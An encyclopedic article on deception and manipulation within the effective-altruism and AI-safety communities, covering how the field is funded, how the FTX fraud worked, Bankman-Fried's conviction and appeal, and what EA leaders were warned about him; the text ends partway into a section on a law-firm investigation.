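# Deception and manipulation in AI-safety communities: the documented cases and the safeguards

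## What counts as deception here, and why is the AI-safety community exposed to it?

AI safety is the effort to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, from its use in cyberattacks to the possibility that people lose control of the systems they build. The AI-safety community includes the researchers, company staff, charities, funders and online forums involved in this work. Donors, colleagues, companies and group leaders have deceived some of its members, and some members are accused of deceiving others. The best-known case is the fraud at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was briefly one of the community's biggest donors.

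Much of the community grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charities they consider effective. In a 2024 survey of the movement, the average age was 32 and about 69% of members were male. Many adherents have taken jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, believing that AI has a good chance of destroying humanity unless someone finds reliable ways to control it.

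EA has no leader, but the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences, the EA Forum and a Community Health team. CEA's head, Zachary Robinson, says the movement is wider than AI. "It would be false to say EA is AI safety," he said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP. The AI-safety community's other main root is the rationalist movement, whose members discuss how to reason well on the forum LessWrong and were arguing about the dangers of AI more than a decade before ChatGPT. Many people belong to both movements, though plenty of AI-safety researchers belong to neither.

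The community has close ties to the AI companies, especially Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the community's largest funder, now works at Anthropic, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), nearly thirty Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. Transformer discloses that its main backer is the funder Karnofsky co-founded. Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, have distanced themselves from EA.

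### Fraud, half-truths, broken promises and manipulation

Fraud is the most serious charge. A person commits it by knowingly giving a false picture of something important to get someone else to hand over money or property. The victim must also rely on that picture and lose by it. For example, the head of a small charity commits fraud by using a forged bank statement to persuade a donor to give $200,000 for a laboratory, then spending the money on a flat.

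Misrepresentation is wider, covering any false statement of fact on which another person relies, whether the speaker lied, was careless or made an honest mistake. Suppose a funder paid for a project because the applicant wrote that a university had agreed to host it, when a professor there had agreed only to read the proposal. This would be misrepresentation even if she had only misread a friendly email. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), she lied only if she believed the statement was false and meant the funder to believe it.

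In a misleading omission, the speaker says something true but leaves out what the listener needs to understand it. For example, a research group might tell a prospective donor that it raised $1 million last year without mentioning that its main funder has since asked for $700,000 back. The statement is true, so it isn't a lie under the traditional definition. Philosophers call such a statement a palter if the speaker intends it to mislead.

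American securities law also distinguishes half-truths from silence. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), an investor sued a company whose business included storing heavy fuel oil, because it had not discussed a coming international cap on sulphur in shipping fuel. The justices held unanimously that, under the anti-fraud rule at issue, investors cannot sue over a pure omission, even where another regulation required disclosure, and must instead point to a statement that the omission made misleading. The ruling applies to securities, not to gifts or friendships, but the same two questions help there too. One is whether the silent person had already said something that the missing fact would have changed, and the other is whether he owed the other side an answer.

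Breaking a promise is not always deception. A donor might pledge three years of a researcher's salary, then stop paying when his shares collapse after the first year. He deceived her if he never meant to keep the pledge, or if he knew for months that the money was gone and let her keep hiring. Outsiders can rarely prove what someone intended when they made a promise, so these disputes often remain allegations.

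Manipulating a person may not require a false statement either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but philosophers disagree about how to define it. Some define it as influence that bypasses the target's reasoning, others as trickery or as pressure. Common tactics include guilt trips, peer pressure and gaslighting, which means making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the manipulator's. A team leader might tell a junior researcher that resigning would prove she does not care whether humanity survives, and that her housemates will drop her. The encyclopedia entry also makes the general point that making a person feel guilty may not be manipulative if what she plans really is seriously wrong. This matters a great deal in the AI-safety community, because people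 who sincerely think human survival is at issue can appeal to guilt in good faith, and an outsider will have trouble telling that from manipulation.

### Findings, admissions and allegations

The evidence behind public charges of deception varies widely in strength. A finding is a conclusion by a court, a regulator or a formal investigation. An admission is a statement by the responsible person or organisation that the conduct happened. An allegation is a public charge that no finding or admission has settled, and it remains an allegation however many people repeat it.

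Defendants often settle lawsuits without conceding anything, and such a settlement is neither a finding nor an admission of deception. A court that dismisses a claim because the plaintiff sued too late has not decided whether deception took place. If the accused organisation commissions an investigation and keeps the report private, the findings carry less weight than those of a trial in which each side could question the other's witnesses. People may also admit to less than they are accused of, for example by conceding that they should have disclosed a fact but denying that they meant to hide it.

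### Where the money comes from and how it travels

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Its grants against biological risks, such as engineered pandemics, grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

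Those sums are part of a larger budget. Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Estimates of how much goes to long-term risks vary with the source and the period. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile account, cites a grants database figure of nearly $490 million out of roughly $840 million for 2025, compared with about $150 million for global health. Robinson maintains that across the movement global health has received much more than AI for many years. A single gift can also change the balance. In July 2026, Coefficient announced $1 billion for GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for its work on global health, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*.

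The other funders are much smaller. The AI safety figures in the table below come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026. Many of the figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Who stands behind it | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60m | $350m |
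| OpenAI Foundation | Its own large stake in OpenAI | none | $250m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | $30m | $100m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $10m | no estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| Manifund | Donors who give through individual grantmakers | $6m | $6m |
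| Long-Term Future Fund | Donors to a fund that began inside CEA | $3m | no estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | none | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | A training organisation | none | $4m |

On these numbers, Coefficient supplied nearly three-quarters of the money in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. Its share is falling because wealth from the AI companies has begun to arrive. The OpenAI Foundation has committed at least $1 billion over a year, though according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, that sum covers disease research, jobs and other programmes as well as what the foundation calls AI resilience.

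Much more money may follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer valued the pledges at about $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. Jacobin valued the company at around $1.5 trillion at its November share offering, which would make the pledges worth roughly $150 billion if the founders' stakes had not shrunk. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40 billion a year to American giving. He relied on another author's model, in which donors hold $370 billion in new charitable assets and spend a tenth of them each year. He had "basically no idea" how much would pass through Coefficient. The Anthropic pledges are not legally binding, and nobody has promised that the money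 will go to AI safety.

Several other people usually stand between a donor and a researcher. A donor who has no time to study charities can pay into a pooled fund. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* invites contributors to leave the investigation of budgets and track records to its grantmakers, who can act on urgent opportunities within days. Manifund gives individuals, called regrantors, a budget and lets each decide alone where the money goes. A project with no legal entity of its own needs a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives its money and signs its contracts. Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, did this for many EA projects, including CEA, until it spun them out. A donor may therefore be relying on an adviser, who relies on a regrantor, who relies on a friend's good opinion, and possibly none of them has looked at the accounts.

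Coefficient can also approve large grants quickly. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and staff have shortened their investigations. Twelve days after the first conversation, they approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute.

### Why deception might find an easy target

AI safety depends on a few donors for funding. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and reports that many of its leading grantees want most of their money to come from elsewhere. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an EA Forum post, compares this to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. A charity in such a market has little reason to ask awkward questions about the buyer. Some of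 the independent groups that examine AI companies may soon depend on those companies' shareholders for money. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that outside scrutiny will then rise and fall with share prices.

The community also relies on trust in shared values where others would use checks, partly because so few people are available to do the checking. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient, describes tens of billions of dollars waiting on a "tiny number" of advisers and tells applicants that they would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. A temporary grantmaker, brought in from the community by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote in reply that they look into grant applicants for a month or two and then direct millions on common-sense grounds, such as whether a group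 seems good and needs money. This may well be a sensible way to choose research, but it is a poor way to catch liars, because they take care to seem good.

Secrecy makes this worse. The recruitment post lists access to private information about grantees as one of the job's attractions, and in the same discussion a Coefficient grantmaker mentioned knowing specific things that counted against some of the other fund's grantees. Another reader proposed that the two funders share what they know. Funders have decent reasons for discretion, since a rumour can ruin an innocent applicant, but someone quietly turned down by one funder can apply to the next with a clean record. Coefficient also does not publish all of its grants.

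The belief that the stakes are extreme also exposes the community to deception. Coefficient explains its faster decisions partly by the chance that AI will transform the world within a few years, in which case each month of checking uses up some of the time left to act. Someone convinced that a project may save humanity can also use that belief to justify misleading a donor about it, or keeping quiet about a colleague who did. How often anyone has reasoned this way has to be judged from the individual cases.

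Work, housing and friendship overlap too. Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community", and Berger disclosed in a footnote to his annual letter that his wife had joined MATS, a training programme that Coefficient funds. Careful organisations ought to disclose such ties. The overlap is harder to deal with for junior staff. A young researcher's manager may also be her landlord or her housemate's partner, and she could lose both her job and her home if she complained.

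None of this proves that the community is unusually easy to fool. Professional investors lose money to fraud every year, and well-known venture capital firms backed FTX. Churches and immigrant associations have long attracted swindlers who exploit shared membership, a practice American regulators call affinity fraud. Rich donors in general may also have a poor record. *Rates of criminality amongst Giving Pledge signatories*, also on the EA Forum, covered 115 of the billionaires who have promised to give away most of their wealth, and reported that 25% had been accused of financial misconduct and 10% convicted. An earlier estimate by the same author found that only 1–2% of the larger companies from the start-up programme Y Combinator had faced serious allegations of fraud.

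Readers found faults in the figures. The author had counted civil judgments as convictions, although civil courts require less proof than criminal courts. The billionaires were also older than the Y Combinator founders, so they had had more time to face accusations, and the study didn't compare them with billionaires who had not signed the pledge. One commenter reached the opposite conclusion by measuring scandals per donor per year. Many of the pledge's signatories have been wealthy for decades, whereas two of EA's largest donors had been very rich for only a few years when courts convicted them of felonies. By that measure, the yearly risk from a large EA donor might be around ten times the risk other charities face.

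Two cases are too few to show that deceivers succeed more often here than elsewhere. The claim that one success does more damage here is easier to defend, because the money comes from a small number of donors, whereas a university with ten thousand donors can survive the disgrace of any one of them. Another reader of the study concluded that recruiting more donors raises the odds that one of them is a crook, but also makes the community less dependent on each one.

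## What did Sam Bankman-Fried hide from the people he funded?

Bankman-Fried hid from his grantees that his companies were spending billions of dollars that belonged to FTX's customers. The grantees hired staff and let him benefit from their reputations based on a false picture of his companies' finances, which the criminal case later disproved. He did not defraud them in the strict sense, since he gave them money instead of taking it.

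### How the fraud worked

Bankman-Fried controlled two companies. Alameda Research, which he founded in 2017, traded cryptocurrency, largely with borrowed money. FTX, founded in 2019, was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade. By 2022 they were trading $10–15 billion a day, according to the appeals judge Parker (2026) in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*. Under FTX's terms of service, the company did not own customers' digital assets and could not borrow them.

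*The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (Williams, Kudla and colleagues, 2024) describes two routes by which customers' money reached Alameda. Prosecutors wrote it, so its characterizations should be treated with caution, but it cites trial testimony and exhibits for each step. In the simpler route, FTX told customers to wire dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, some in the name of a shell company called North Dimension, and Alameda spent the money.

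Alameda also took customers' money through FTX's software. When an ordinary customer's debts exceeded their collateral, the exchange automatically sold their holdings. On Bankman-Fried's orders, his co-founder Gary Wang changed the code to exempt Alameda from this rule, let its balance fall below zero and give it a $65 billion credit line. Alameda had a legitimate claim to some credit because it was FTX's main market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade. But $65 billion was more than five times what customers still had on the exchange in its last week. A customer who had deposited $1,000 still saw $1,000 in her account after Alameda had taken it, and she would find out only if too many customers tried to withdraw their money at once.

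Bankman-Fried had several chances to stop. In 2021 he wanted to buy back FTX shares worth about $2 billion from Binance, a rival exchange. Caroline Ellison, who became Alameda's chief executive, warned him that Alameda would have to borrow from FTX to do it, and he told her to get it done. That autumn he asked her what would happen if Alameda put another $3 billion into start-ups and similar investments. Alameda's lenders could demand repayment at any time, and much of their collateral was FTT, a token issued by FTX itself. Ellison calculated that, without counting FTT and a few related tokens, Alameda owed $2.7 billion more than it owned. If the market fell and the lenders demanded repayment, Alameda could repay them only with FTX customers' money. She advised against the investments, but he made them anyway.

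The market fell in May and June 2022, and Alameda repaid its lenders about $6.5 billion, almost 70% of which was customers' money. The lenders asked for an up-to-date balance sheet before lending again, so Ellison prepared seven misleading versions. Bankman-Fried picked the seventh, which hid around $10 billion borrowed from FTX and about $5 billion lent to him and other insiders.

By September, Alameda was using about $13.7 billion of customers' money. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, confronted Bankman-Fried and asked him to cut back. Bankman-Fried conceded that they were "a little short on deliverable", but later that month he sent $250 million to an investment firm.

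On 2 November 2022 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw. Five days later Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter: "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." He had estimated in an internal document of about 6 November that FTX's funds covered roughly a third of what it owed its remaining customers. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

### The criminal case

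In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts: wire fraud against customers and against Alameda's lenders, conspiracy to commit each of those frauds, and conspiracies to commit securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering. Wang, Ellison and Singh testified against him under cooperation agreements, which gave them a reason to blame him, but the code, the spreadsheets and his own messages supported their testimony on the main points.

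Bankman-Fried told the jury that he had not defrauded anyone or taken customers' funds, and that his biggest mistake was not having a team to manage risk. He claimed that he was surprised in October 2022 by Alameda's $8 billion debt to FTX, but thought Alameda could repay everyone because its assets exceeded its debts by $10 billion. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, concluded that he had repeatedly committed perjury (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Prosecutors asked for 40 to 50 years in prison. In March 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to 25 and ordered him to forfeit just over $11 billion.

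On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that FTX had only been short of cash and that Kaplan had wrongly kept the jury from hearing how well his investments later did. Three appeals judges rejected this on 12 June 2026, relying on the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in *Kousisis v. United States*. Under that ruling, a person who obtains property through an important lie commits fraud even if he doesn't intend the victim to lose money. Parker wrote that Bankman-Fried had defrauded the customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, whether or not the assets he bought went up in value.

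His remaining options are poor. In April 2026 Kaplan refused him a new trial and called his claim that the government had threatened witnesses "wildly conspiratorial", according to Bitcoin Magazine. In June the Justice Department listed his application for a pardon from President Trump, The Straits Times reported in *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026). Trump has said he will not grant it. White points out in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that Bankman-Fried applied for a pardon "after completion of sentence", which would restore rights such as voting but would not release him early. In September Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take up his case, according to Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026).

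### The Future Fund and the Anthropic shares

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, a few months after Ellison's warning, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. AI safety was one of its main interests. It aimed to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, led a staff of four, and William MacAskill was an unpaid adviser.

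The fund aimed to move fast. It held an open call that lasted about three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications, and it appointed around a hundred regrantors, whose choices staff checked mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. At the end of June 2022 the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Regrantors had made 168 of these, and 69 came from the open call. The remaining 25, which staff had found themselves, accounted for more than half the money. By September the fund's published total had passed $160 million. These figures are for money promised, some of which never arrived. An outside estimate from 2023 put the share for AI safety at roughly $30 million.

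The fund published its June figures in the same month that Alameda was using customers' deposits to repay its lenders. The fund's staff were assessing proposals with some care while the company funding the grants was insolvent by any ordinary standard.

Bankman-Fried's largest payment to anyone connected with AI safety was Alameda's investment of about $500 million in Anthropic, in a funding round announced in April 2022. This was nearly four times what the Future Fund had committed by June. Williams and colleagues list Anthropic among the purchases made with customers' money. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares, just under 8% of the company, in two rounds in 2024 for $884 million and $452 million. At Anthropic's current valuation, they would be worth tens of billions of dollars, even after heavy dilution. The sale helped to repay customers, and Bankman-Fried's supporters cite the investment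 as proof of his judgement. But the customers had not agreed to invest in an AI company, and they would have borne the loss if it had failed.

### What grantees believed

Grantees thought their money came from Bankman-Fried's personal fortune, earned from trading and exchange fees. FTX did earn real fees, but prosecutors told the court that he had made charitable donations "using other people's money". They argued, in a passage reprinted by HackerNoon, that he deserved no credit for gifts made with the proceeds of fraud. The verdict shows that Alameda could not have kept up its spending without customers' deposits. It does not prove that every dollar he gave was stolen, because the jury did not have to decide where any particular grant came from.

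Bankman-Fried repeatedly claimed that Alameda, his trading firm, had no privileged access to FTX, his exchange, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*. Several investors asked about this before buying shares, and he and his staff assured them that Alameda got no special treatment. FTX's website also displayed an invented figure for the insurance fund that was supposed to cover trading losses. A charity that had asked him the same questions in 2022 would probably have got the same answers, though it could still have asked for evidence.

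Bankman-Fried's frugality was partly real, which made it more persuasive. Fortune (2024) describes the "beaten up Toyota Corolla" that went with his claims of altruism, and the prosecutors conceded that he had not spent the stolen money on nice clothes or cars. However, Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried thought the Corolla was better for his image than a luxury car. He lived with friends in a $30 million penthouse in the Bahamas, part of more than $100 million of property bought there with customers' money.

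He also presented himself as a man of principle. In the summer of 2022 he told Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, that people should not do harmful things for a greater good. By then he had approved the false balance sheet. Singh testified that Bankman-Fried had, even earlier, ordered false, backdated entries to raise FTX's 2021 revenue above $1 billion.

Piper wrote to Bankman-Fried again a few days after the bankruptcy. When she asked whether the ethics had been mostly a front, he agreed that a lot of it had been, though not all. He described a game in which Westerners repeat the approved phrases to be liked. After she published the messages, he complained that he had thought he was talking to a friend. He said in later interviews that he had meant companies doing good for publicity, and that he had been sincere about causes such as preventing pandemics. Parts of the exchange fit that explanation.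 But when Piper reminded him in the same exchange of what he had said in the summer about harmful means, he backed away from it.

The Future Fund's staff and MacAskill resigned together on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They said they had fundamental questions about the honesty of the business behind the fund and expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grants. MacAskill then wrote on Twitter that he thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customers' deposits to rescue Alameda, and promised to apologise if new facts cleared them. He wrote that if they had committed fraud, they had abandoned the principles of effective altruism, and he was ashamed if goodwill towards ideas he had spent his career promoting had helped to disguise the fraud.

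Some readers replied that MacAskill's anger was not enough, and asked what he had checked before letting the fund use his name. Others thought it unfair to expect a philosopher to spot what professional investors had missed. The first group had a point, because MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried for about ten years and could judge his character better than the investors could. What MacAskill and others had heard about Bankman-Fried's character before 2022 is covered with the earlier warnings.

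### Did his ethics cause the fraud or cover for it?

Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by their total effect on everyone's well-being. As a student he had heard MacAskill argue for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. In a letter to the court quoted by Fortune (2024), his mother wrote that utilitarianism "resonated strongly" with what he already believed and gave him a more systematic way to think about it.

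Ellison gave the best evidence that these views contributed to the fraud. She told the jury that Bankman-Fried saw no good utilitarian case for rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal", and thought the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good. She said working for him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal". She also recalled him saying he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good.

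If the world is worth V today, the bet offers an even chance of nothing or more than 2V, so its expected value is more than V. But someone who accepts the same bet whenever it comes up will almost certainly lose everything, since the chance of surviving ten flips is one in 1,024. Bankman-Fried ran Alameda in much the same way, but with other people's savings. His lawyer told the judge that he makes decisions "with math in his head" rather than malice in his heart, as quoted in DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud*. The lawyer was pleading for mercy, but his description also fits Ellison's account.

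Those who think Bankman-Fried used ethics only as a cover point to his messages to Piper, the Corolla and the way he spent the money. Someone trying to do the most good would have little obvious need for a $30 million penthouse or a basketball arena named after his company. Prosecutors said he pursued wealth and power, and people with no interest in moral philosophy have committed similar frauds. At sentencing, Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried knew his conduct was criminal and regretted only that he had misjudged his chances of getting caught.

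Bankman-Fried's spending is weak evidence of his motives. He could have told himself that the arena brought in customers and the political donations bought influence over pandemic policy, and someone who believes that good enough consequences justify anything can excuse almost any purchase. His messages are also weak evidence, since he sent them in the week his companies collapsed and later reinterpreted them. Ellison's testimony deserves more weight because it describes what he said during the fraud, and because she incriminated herself as well. But it shows how he justified breaking rules, which may differ from why he wanted to break them. The courts didn't need to determine his motives, because Kaplan had told the jurors that even an honest belief that the victims would benefit in the end could not excuse deliberately deceiving them to get their money.

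MacAskill argued in defence that effective altruists had long opposed using good ends to justify bad means. He cited his own book *What We Owe The Future*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and an essay by Holden Karnofsky, published two months before the collapse, on the dangers of trying to maximise any one thing. Many utilitarians add that the fraud was wrong by their own standard, because a careful calculation would have counted the ruined customers and the damage to every cause Bankman-Fried supported. Critics reply that this standard forbids theft only when the expected harm outweighs the expected good, and that Bankman-Fried trusted his own calculations more than almost anyone.

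## Who had been warned about Bankman-Fried, and what did they do?

In 2018 and 2019, former colleagues of Bankman-Fried warned three leading effective altruists, MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, about his honesty, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023). MacAskill has since confirmed that he heard complaints, but the ones he describes concern recklessness and bad management. None of those who gave the warnings claims to have foreseen the theft, and the colleagues who quit Alameda left a year before FTX existed.

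### Donor, employee and trustee

Bankman-Fried was already an insider when the warnings came. While working as a trader at Jane Street, he became one of CEA's largest donors and one of the four largest donors to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. His gifts made up at least a tenth of what 80,000 Hours raised in its first six years. He then worked for CEA as its director of development for about two months, before leaving to start Alameda in the autumn of 2017. He also sat on the board of CEA's American charity until 2019, having joined in 2016 by one account.

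MacAskill has confirmed the board seat and, less definitely, the donations. Information about the amounts and the job comes from outside accounts, including reporting by Michael Lewis, who wrote a book about FTX. In July 2024 an EA Forum user published a long review of the public record. The review noted that 80,000 Hours discussed FTX on its "mistakes" page without mentioning that Bankman-Fried had been a major donor. The reviewer saw nothing wrong with accepting the gifts, but thought readers should know about them when judging how the charities had treated Bankman-Fried.

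### The walkout at Alameda

Alameda began as an EA project. Bankman-Fried's co-founder had been CEA's chief executive, nearly all the early staff were effective altruists, and the founders planned to give half the profits to EA causes. Jaan Tallinn lent the firm about $110 million in the cryptocurrency Ether, and another EA donor invested $6 million.

By early 2018, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, was losing money. A former engineer told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and that Bankman-Fried treated its operating funds and trading capital as "all one pool". In a document prepared for a confrontation with him, senior colleagues accused him of gross negligence, "misreporting numbers" and failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." Some also believed he had agreed to own only 40% of the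 company and had then registered himself as its sole owner.

In early April four executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned, and threatened to leave if he didn't. He refused the next day. They quit, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. Through a lawyer, Bankman-Fried declined to answer TIME's questions.

Nobody disputes the walkout, but the people involved disagree about why it happened. An employee who left after about three months gave a milder account in *some comments on the recent ftx time article*, a reply to TIME on the EA Forum. The employee wrote that Bankman-Fried was a bad manager who never prepared for their meetings, and that the firm's accounting was poor. But by this account he also let the employee tell applicants not to join, and paid cash for a promised shareholding that nobody had put in writing. The employee thought the ownership dispute was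 more complicated than TIME implied. Lewis's book describes a quarrel over whether to tell investors that $4 million had gone missing, but a former manager checked the agenda for the buyout meeting and found no mention of it.

The planning document is good evidence that several senior colleagues accused Bankman-Fried of lying in 2018, but weaker evidence that he had lied, because they wrote it to force him out.

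### What the three leaders heard

TIME interviewed seven people and reviewed emails and documents from the period. Four people told TIME that the co-founder and others had warned all three men in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it. The warnings covered Bankman-Fried's honesty, his control over the company and inappropriate relationships with subordinates. At least three people spoke to MacAskill personally. In emails among senior figures, one person wrote that they had raised concerns about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness with MacAskill and that he had dismissed them as "rumor".

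These are still allegations. Beckstead and MacAskill declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an investigation then under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. MacAskill replied a year later in *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024).

MacAskill wrote that he heard about the dispute only after it was over. The people who had left called Bankman-Fried reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and inclined to double down when he could have settled for a lower return. MacAskill gave several reasons for advising the Future Fund despite this. The investor closest to the dispute, whom he considered his most reliable source, had reduced his stake in Alameda but kept part of it. The people who quit had expected Alameda to fail, and it had apparently made a fortune. By 2022 some of them were trading on FTX, taking Future Fund grants or making grants on its behalf.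 MacAskill showed a draft of this account to several people who had left or cut their investment, and they told him it was accurate.

His list of complaints contains nothing about lying. He said in an interview that he had heard of only one relationship, in mid-2022, and had heard nothing bad about it. The July 2024 reviewer pointed out that he had not denied hearing complaints about ethics, and worried that his statements might be true but misleading.

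The email is better evidence than anyone's later recollection because its writer had no reason at the time to blame MacAskill for a fraud at FTX. It suggests that at least one person questioned Bankman-Fried's honesty in a conversation with MacAskill, though it gives only one side of that conversation. MacAskill may have seen the complaint as part of a quarrel between founders and later remembered only the quarrel.

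The former engineer also told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" the co-founder in a phone call in late 2018. The engineer was with her at the airport where she took the call, and spoke to her straight afterwards. When Greenberg (2024) asked MacAskill about this in a podcast interview, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal*, he said he remembered a heated conversation about a different matter and no threat. He also said that he had since contacted the co-founder and that she did not think he had meant to intimidate her.

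### What they did about it

After the walkout, MacAskill asked the investor whether Bankman-Fried should leave CEA's board, and the investor saw no need. A CEA employee separately suggested that Bankman-Fried step down, partly because CEA now employed people who had left Alameda unhappy with him. He stayed on the board until mid-2019. MacAskill says Bankman-Fried agreed to leave because he had become busier and CEA was starting to reform its board.

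CEA may also have looked into the allegations. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reported that CEA's trustees considered claims of unethical business practices at Alameda that year and took no action. Bankman-Fried was an investor in Semafor. TIME reported that MacAskill helped conduct an internal investigation relating to CEA and Alameda in 2019. Each report relies on a single anonymous source, and they may describe the same review with one of the dates wrong. CEA declined to comment to Semafor and did not answer TIME's questions about Bankman-Fried's departure. If TIME's source is right, MacAskill was helping to examine complaints about a friend, including some that people had originally brought to him.

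By early 2021, CEA had another reason to look closely at its donors. American prosecutors had charged one of them, Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, with failing to set up adequate checks against money laundering. CEA promised a policy for vetting all donors and hired an outside firm to research anyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. Forum users asked in 2024 whether anyone had applied the policy to Bankman-Fried.

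Beckstead became chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the Future Fund's parent, in November 2021. Before advising the fund, MacAskill asked a successful cryptocurrency investor with no ties to EA about Bankman-Fried, and was told, "He is a god." In 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" By then the Future Fund was giving roughly $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. MacAskill has since said that he only wanted the two men to talk, and that he hates having helped to improve Bankman-Fried's reputation.

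The last known warning came in July 2022, four months before the collapse. According to the New Yorker, someone wrote in a private Slack channel for EA leaders that a person in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. The writer saw "some chance" that Bankman-Fried's reputation would get "much, much worse" and damage EA, but admitted having no data on how likely that was. A participant told the magazine that few people responded, mostly to say thanks. The participant could not imagine that the message had gone unnoticed. MacAskill said he did not recall seeing it. By July 2024, nobody had publicly disputed that the message existed, or explained who had read it and what they did next. The writer treated the investigation as a public relations problem, and a reader could easily have passed the message to a press officer without asking whether the money was safe to take.

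### The Mintz investigation

Soon after the collapse, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Robinson, who took over its American charity in January 2023, later said that Effective Ventures wanted to prepare for possible lawsuits and to show Britain's charity regulator that it was acting on its own initiative. Another aim, Robinson said, was to learn whether anyone should lose an influential position because of something they had done. Mintz's lawyers held dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. Legal fees for this and related work exceeded $750,000.

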